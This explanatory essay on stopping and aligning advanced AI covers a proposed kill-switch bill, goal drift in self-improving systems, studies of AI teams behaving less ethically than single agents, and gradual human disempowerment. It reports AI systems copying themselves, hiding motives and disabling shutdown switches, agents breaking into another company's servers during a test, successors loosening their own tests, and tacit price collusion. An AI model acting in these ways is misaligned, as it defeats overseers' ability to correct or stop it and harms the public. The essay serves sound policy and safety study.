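A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. For a company that earned the minimum $500 million a year from the system, 25 days of maximum fines would equal that revenue. The secretary would have to verify that the company had complied, for example by inspection.

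The bill would deal best with a developer that can stop its model but does not want to. It puts no duties on electricity companies and covers a data centre's owner only if the owner also provides the AI, so it would do little about the last two steps of the ladder. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals more broadly for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system rather than on how to carry out the decision. This bill does require companies to prepare the technical means, but only within their own systems. A developer that has published its model's weights could turn off its own service but not copies running elsewhere.

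The bill might not have covered the incident that its supporters cite. Most of the agents in July were instances of an unreleased model, which OpenAI neither offered to customers nor earned money from. The same gap would leave out a self-improving system whose versions all stayed inside the company. The bill's definitions also exclude incidents during "structured testing", and the July agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. A court might decide that the test ended when they broke into another company's servers, but clearer wording would avoid the dispute.

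A kill switch also has to work on a system that may resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models can copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that people have already caught them trying all three. The company should therefore keep the switch outside any system the model can change, and test it regularly.

The U.S. Congress's official record identifies the bill as H.R. 9917. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed it as in committee in late August. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

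Barnett wants governments to act earlier by tracking chips, checking their locations, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These measures would not stop a system on their own, but they would leave fewer unknown places where one could run.

### When people depend on the system

A shutdown that is legal and technically possible may still do too much harm for anyone to order it. Barnett expects this obstacle to grow as businesses, armies and private individuals come to rely on AI, because the harm from restricting it will be immediate and obvious. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act has already raised worries about how businesses would keep operating if the government ordered a shutdown of the models they use.

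Suppose a network of agents handles the orders, payments and deliveries behind a tenth of a $30 trillion economy. If that activity stopped completely, the loss would be about $8.2 billion a day, or $82 billion over ten days. Suppose also that an official sees a 1% chance that the network will cause a disaster. If the official compared only expected costs, they would order a ten-day shutdown only if the disaster would cost more than $8.2 trillion. If backups could do nine tenths of the network's work, the shutdown would cost $8.2 billion, and the threshold would fall to $820 billion.

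Good backups make people safer even if they are never used, because officials can order a shutdown on weaker evidence. The Kill Switch Act would have the secretary consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move essential work to a backup or an earlier version of the AI. But in an agent network, the backup may depend on the same payment service or popular model as the system it replaces. The owners can check for this by scheduling an hour-long shutdown of part of the network.

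Officials could start with automatic halts for the agents involved, or close one marketplace, and leave the rest of the network running. That might be enough, but the harmful activity may use the same agents as the useful work, and other agents may take over the jobs of those that are halted. The more of the network officials have to stop, the closer the disruption comes to that of a full shutdown.

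| Form | What stopping it requires | Who has to act | What could prevent it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One self-improving system | Shut down the model and secure its weights before a copy gets out | One company, or a court if it refuses | The system has tampered with its monitoring, or has already copied itself | Lost research, and perhaps the company's lead |
| Many copies of one model | Withdraw the model from every machine that runs it | The developer if the weights are secret; every holder if they are public | One leaked file | All the copies' work stops at once unless a different model can take over |
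| Coalition of distinct AIs | Stop enough members at about the same time, and remove their shared records | Several companies, perhaps under several governments | One operator refuses, or the members that remain find new partners | Each operator loses its system, and those that stop first may fall behind |
| Agent network | Close the services that many agents share, then stop the harmful agents one by one | Many owners, along with payment, cloud and model companies | New agents take over the work, or officials can't accept the cost | Lost trade and services: about $8 billion a day in the example, or $0.8 billion with good backups |
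| Copies outside any operator's control | Remove copies faster than they spread, and secure the machines they could use next | The owner of every affected machine, with help from security and internet companies | Copying outpaces removal, or a few copies survive | A long search; if that fails, measures that could cut off electricity or the internet for everyone |

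## Aligning one mind or many

People would rarely need to shut down a system if they could be sure it had goals they endorsed. With a single system, the developer has only one set of goals to get right, testers can examine the whole system, and a correction applies to everything it does. But if the developer gets the goals wrong, no rival of similar strength can hold the system back. The goals may also change each time the system rebuilds itself.

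### Would a system protect its goals?

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced goal-seeking systems would protect their goals from change. Suppose a system's goal is to preserve a forest, and an update would make it prefer selling timber. The system would judge the update by its current goal. Selling timber would leave less forest standing, so the system would reject the update.

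This would make good goals last, but it would also make bad ones hard to correct. A system with bad goals wouldn't necessarily improve them as it became more capable. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* compares such a system to a serial killer, who might become more intelligent and disciplined without becoming kinder.

The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that a system could pass its goals on to a successor even if it tried. In one example from *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), a developer rewards an AI for making paperclips. The AI makes them by bending metal, and in training it comes to value the bending itself. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, and comes to value casting. The developer gets more paperclips, but by the first AI's standard the successor is a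 failure, and it competes with the first AI for metal.

Something similar happened in an experiment that Salib describes, in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. Training always included more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. An AI could copy its reward into a successor, but not its learned goals, since nobody can read those from a model's weights. Even an exact copy might not help, because if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", the copy would compete with the original.

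Salib concludes that an AI that understood this danger would avoid improving itself until it had solved alignment. He expects AIs to recognise the danger before they can improve themselves, and to solve alignment last, so progress might pause at roughly human level. The most dangerous AI would be one that learned early how to align successors with itself, because it could improve as fast as possible while keeping goals that people reject.

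This prediction assumes that AIs decide whether to build their successors. So far people decide, and the agents at AI companies do the research people assign them. In Hao and Ho's hypothetical situations, the untrained models nearly always chose a successor that would follow the operator. They showed little sign of the self-interest that Salib's argument requires, though a more capable system might choose differently.

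### Goals that drift

A system's goals could also change without anyone, including the system itself, intending it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that gradually comes to favour publishable findings over independent replication. Its output would rise with each update, so every update might look like an improvement.

Mathematical results on goal preservation offer limited reassurance. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that they cover idealised agents under particular conditions. A self-improving system may also rewrite the process that selects its successors. If the fifth version relaxes the test that the sixth has to pass, passing no longer shows that the sixth meets the original standard.

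Suppose each new version has a 5% chance of a harmful change in goals that testers miss. After ten versions, the chance of at least one such change is about 40%. Small changes can also add up. If testers compare each version only with the one before it and accept differences of up to 2%, ten versions could move the system about 20% from its starting point without failing a test. Testers can catch this drift by also comparing each version with the original.

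*SAHOO* (2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index" for this purpose. It combines several measures of change, such as shifts in vocabulary and structure, and sets its alarm thresholds during a calibration period. The index could alert testers to a change, but a change in wording doesn't always mean a change in goals. A system might simply have learned new technical terms. Its goals might also change without affecting its wording.

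### Consistent members, inconsistent group

A developer could align each of several AIs and still get a group that behaves badly. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied how this happens in human groups. Their best-known example, the discursive dilemma, can arise with only three members and two questions.

Suppose three AI agents advise a hospital on a new drug. The hospital will approve it only if it works (p) and is safe (q).

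| | The drug works (p) | The drug is safe (q) | It works and is safe (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each agent's answers are consistent, the majority's answers contradict each other, because most agents accept that the drug works and most accept that it is safe, yet most deny that it is both.

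The hospital could work out the answer from the first two columns, but it would then approve a drug that two of its three advisers reject. It could instead count only the votes in the third column and reject the drug, but a majority would disagree with either reason it gave. Whoever chooses the procedure therefore has some control over the result. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting method can always avoid such contradictions if it accepts every consistent set of opinions and treats all members and all questions alike.

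If the agents' opinions on p and q were as random as coin tosses, three agents would end up in this position in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9% of the time. In very large groups, the figure approaches 25%. Copies of one model would agree more often, so they would have this problem less often.

A committee that notices the contradiction can discuss it, but a network may have no point at which anyone would notice it. For example, one service might collect opinions on whether drugs work, another might collect opinions on whether they are safe, and a purchasing agent might order any drug that passes both. Testers who examined each agent separately would find nothing wrong with its reasoning.

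List and Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right, with beliefs and goals that differ from those of their members. Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to AI, suggesting that groups of AIs could become agents as companies do. If so, people would have to align the group as well as its members.

### Harms that no agent intends

A group can also do harm without having a shared goal. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues tested in 2020 learned to keep prices high without communicating, even though each was designed only to increase its own seller's profit. In a real market, customers would have paid more.

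In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how a similar process could threaten everyone. Companies in his story hand more and more management to AI because those that do grow faster. The automated companies trade mainly with each other and become too fast and complex for people to follow. Even if no AI hates people or plans a takeover, the companies gradually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

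Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. If one company slows down to protect the water supply, a competitor takes its customers. Aligning each AI with its owner would not help, because each already does what its owner wants. People would have to change the conditions all the companies face, for example by limiting how much water anyone can take.

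### Teams compared with single agents

Critch's story is speculative, but researchers have begun to measure whether AI teams behave worse than their members would alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams the same 12 tasks. In ten, an AI consultancy had to write a business proposal. The researchers based these scenarios on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two, agents wrote software.

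Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, an AI grader compared the proposals with Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point scale. Single agents also refused more often, and refusals scored high, but the gap was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Human raters also scored single agents' proposals higher, giving them an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for teams' proposals.

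Dividing the work seems to have caused much of the problem. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, usually did not. Some agents ignored colleagues' objections and then stopped including those colleagues in their emails. The final proposal therefore came mostly from agents that had no objections.

With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks but stayed at 0.14 on a task to build a news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, although single GPT-4.1 agents already had low ethics scores.

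A follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), investigated the cause by testing five Claude models on the two software tasks, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and set-up. Each team had a manager, which divided the job into eight parts, and eight programmers that could not message each other.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost an average of $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to give up one of the goals. In the other task, a news recommender had to attract readers without spreading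 misinformation.

The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams' safety scores were than those of single agents.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 lower | 3 lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 lower | 12 to 17 lower |

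Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Its teams missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than a single agent did. A developer that tested only single agents, or tested teams on only one task, could badly misjudge how its teams would behave elsewhere.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it once they had discovered the harm. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

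Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer responsible for the whole program and able to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. On the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams still scored 8 points lower.

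### When agents influence each other

Discussion, like dividing up the work, can change how a group's members behave. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge moral dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies, which discussed each dilemma for six rounds. The groups were more willing to accept harming one person to help several. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, such as pushing a person to their death, the odds of a higher approval rating rose by about 80%. Reasonable people disagree about such cases, so this change is not necessarily misalignment, but a developer that had tested only single agents would not have predicted it.

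Agents may also follow the majority against their own inclination. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 agents in a group and repeatedly asked one of them to choose between two opinions, A and B, after showing it everyone else's choices. Let m be the share of agents that hold A minus the share that hold B. The probability that an agent chose A closely followed this formula:

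P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

Here β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, h measures the model's own preference for A, and the function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. With the invented values β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 60% of the time, but only 6% of the time if 45 of the 50 agents hold B. From there, the group tends to settle with about 48 agents holding B, although every agent slightly prefers A.

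A temporary push can be enough to cause this. In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion. The group switched sides and did not switch back after those agents left. But on a question about renewable energy, where the model's preference was stronger, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The researchers call a group misaligned when it goes against the model's usual opinion, which may or may not be the better one. The experiments therefore show how a group could abandon a good position, but they don't measure how often groups do something harmful.

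A group's composition also affects its performance. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that groups of models from one family lost more accuracy than mixed groups. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026), groups of 2 to 16 agents did better than independent agents when the most competent members had the most influence. Groups with adversarial members did much worse.

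*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes from several such studies that alignment "does not compose", but acknowledges that none of them showed its agents to be perfectly aligned beforehand, so interaction may have exposed flaws the agents already had. Either way, developers have to test the team, because they have no perfectly aligned agents to build it from.

### The case for many AIs

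People are not perfectly aligned with each other, and societies manage this partly through institutions. Evans and colleagues propose doing the same with AI, which they call institutional alignment. The main method today is to train a model on people's feedback, much as a parent corrects a child, and they doubt that this can work for billions of agents. A court can work with different judges because anyone who fills the role must follow its rules, and AI agents could have similar roles.

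Evans and colleagues also want AIs with different values to check one another. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI might review risk assessments by another branch of government. People would fill some of these roles. The principle comes from the US Constitution, which divides power so that no part of the government has to be trusted to regulate itself.

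The experiments on teams offer some support, since making one agent clearly responsible for safety worked better than hoping that all the agents would look out for it. But ordinary reviewers often failed, so creating a role is not enough. An AI auditor would need the authority to stop the system it was auditing, and would preferably have different blind spots from that system.

In a 2026 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares a world ruled by one AI ("AI monotheism") with a world of many AIs of similar power ("AI polytheism"). Like Bostrom, Millidge points out that having many AIs gives people a chance to learn from failures. The prospect of a single ruler also gives careful developers a reason to race, because a less careful developer might otherwise win. With many AIs, being a few months late is less of a disaster.

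Millidge thinks, with little confidence, that the world of many AIs is somewhat more likely. To take over, the leader would have to improve itself several times before its rivals caught up, and training each successor currently takes months. The rivals could also join forces against the leader, as human players often do in multiplayer strategy games.

Keeping a balance of power among AIs has a drawback, too. Defences that stop a misaligned AI from seizing power would also stop an aligned AI from disarming a misaligned rival. And the balance protects people only if some of the powerful AIs care about or need them. Otherwise the AIs might make a deal that excludes people, as Yudkowsky expects.

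### How people could lose influence gradually

Competition could also shrink the share of resources held by AIs that start out aligned. Suppose two groups of AIs begin with equal resources. One reinvests everything and doubles its resources each year. The other spends a tenth of its yearly gains on helping people, so its resources grow 1.9-fold each year. After ten years, the helpful group has 37% of the total, and after thirty years it has 18%. A tax that made both groups contribute equally would remove the disadvantage, but only if someone could enforce it.

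Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose their influence this way without any AI trying to seize power. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people. In the United States, pay for human work has been about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumers account for nearly 70% of spending. Workers can strike, customers can buy elsewhere, and governments need taxpayers.

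If AI did most of the work, each of these forms of influence would weaken. Companies that kept close human oversight would lose business to those that did not. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. People might still live comfortably for a time on welfare payments or investments, but have little say in what the economy produced. In the worst case, AIs would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities.

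Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this outcome, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios leave out how people would react and describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People interpret new technology, organise for or against it, and sometimes change its course. Their expectations alone can have large effects, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Major conflict over AI might therefore come before the most powerful systems do.

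This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance needs leverage. A strike by lorry drivers works because shops need deliveries, but it would achieve little once AI drove the lorries. People could resist most effectively while the economy still depended on them, but most of them may not see a reason to until later.

### Who answers for the harm

A court can't usefully fine or imprison an AI, so people and companies have to answer for what it does. Holding them responsible gets harder as more of them contribute to the harm. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of two factories on a river, where the fish die only if both pollute. If both do, either could have saved the fish by stopping, so both are responsible and each can blame the other. If one factory's waste were enough to kill the fish, neither could have saved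 them by stopping alone, and each could claim its choice made no difference.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that a group can rule out shared responsibility only if one member makes the decision alone. In groups of more than two, the members may choose who that is. Clear responsibility therefore conflicts with divided power, because a lone decision-maker is easy to hold to account afterwards but nobody can overrule its mistakes. A group could compromise by letting one member approve actions and a few named others veto them. Responsibility for a harmful action would then be shared only among those members.

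The table assigns responsibility by asking who could have prevented the harm. The law in a particular country may differ.

| Form | Who is answerable | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| One self-improving system | The developer, which allowed the system to change itself | The developer may not have been able to foresee what a later version would do |
| Many copies of one model | The developer for flaws in the model, users for harmful instructions, and anyone who altered the model | A flaw and an instruction may both have contributed |
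| Coalition of distinct AIs | Each operator for its own AI, and all of them if they ignored signs of cooperation | Each AI's part may look harmless, and the operators may be in different countries |
| Agent network | Each owner for its own agents, and marketplaces for the rules they set | Perhaps nobody could have prevented the harm alone |
| Copies outside any operator's control | Whoever released the copies or stole the weights, and the developer if its security was poor | The culprit may be unknown, and the owners of hijacked machines are victims too |

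The number of operators matters more for accountability than the number of AIs. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but all of them ran at OpenAI, so there was little doubt about which company was accountable. If each agent had belonged to a different owner, every owner could have pointed out that the attack would have happened without its agent.

The law can miss this kind of harm, as with the pricing programs. American courts generally look for an agreement before they punish companies for fixing prices, and programs that learn separately to keep prices high never make one. Lawmakers could make each seller responsible for what its program learns to do. For harms that no single owner could have prevented, they could require everyone who runs agents in a market to pay into a fund for the victims, as drivers in many countries do for accidents caused by uninsured motorists.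 Somebody would still need the power to change the market's rules to keep the harm from happening again.
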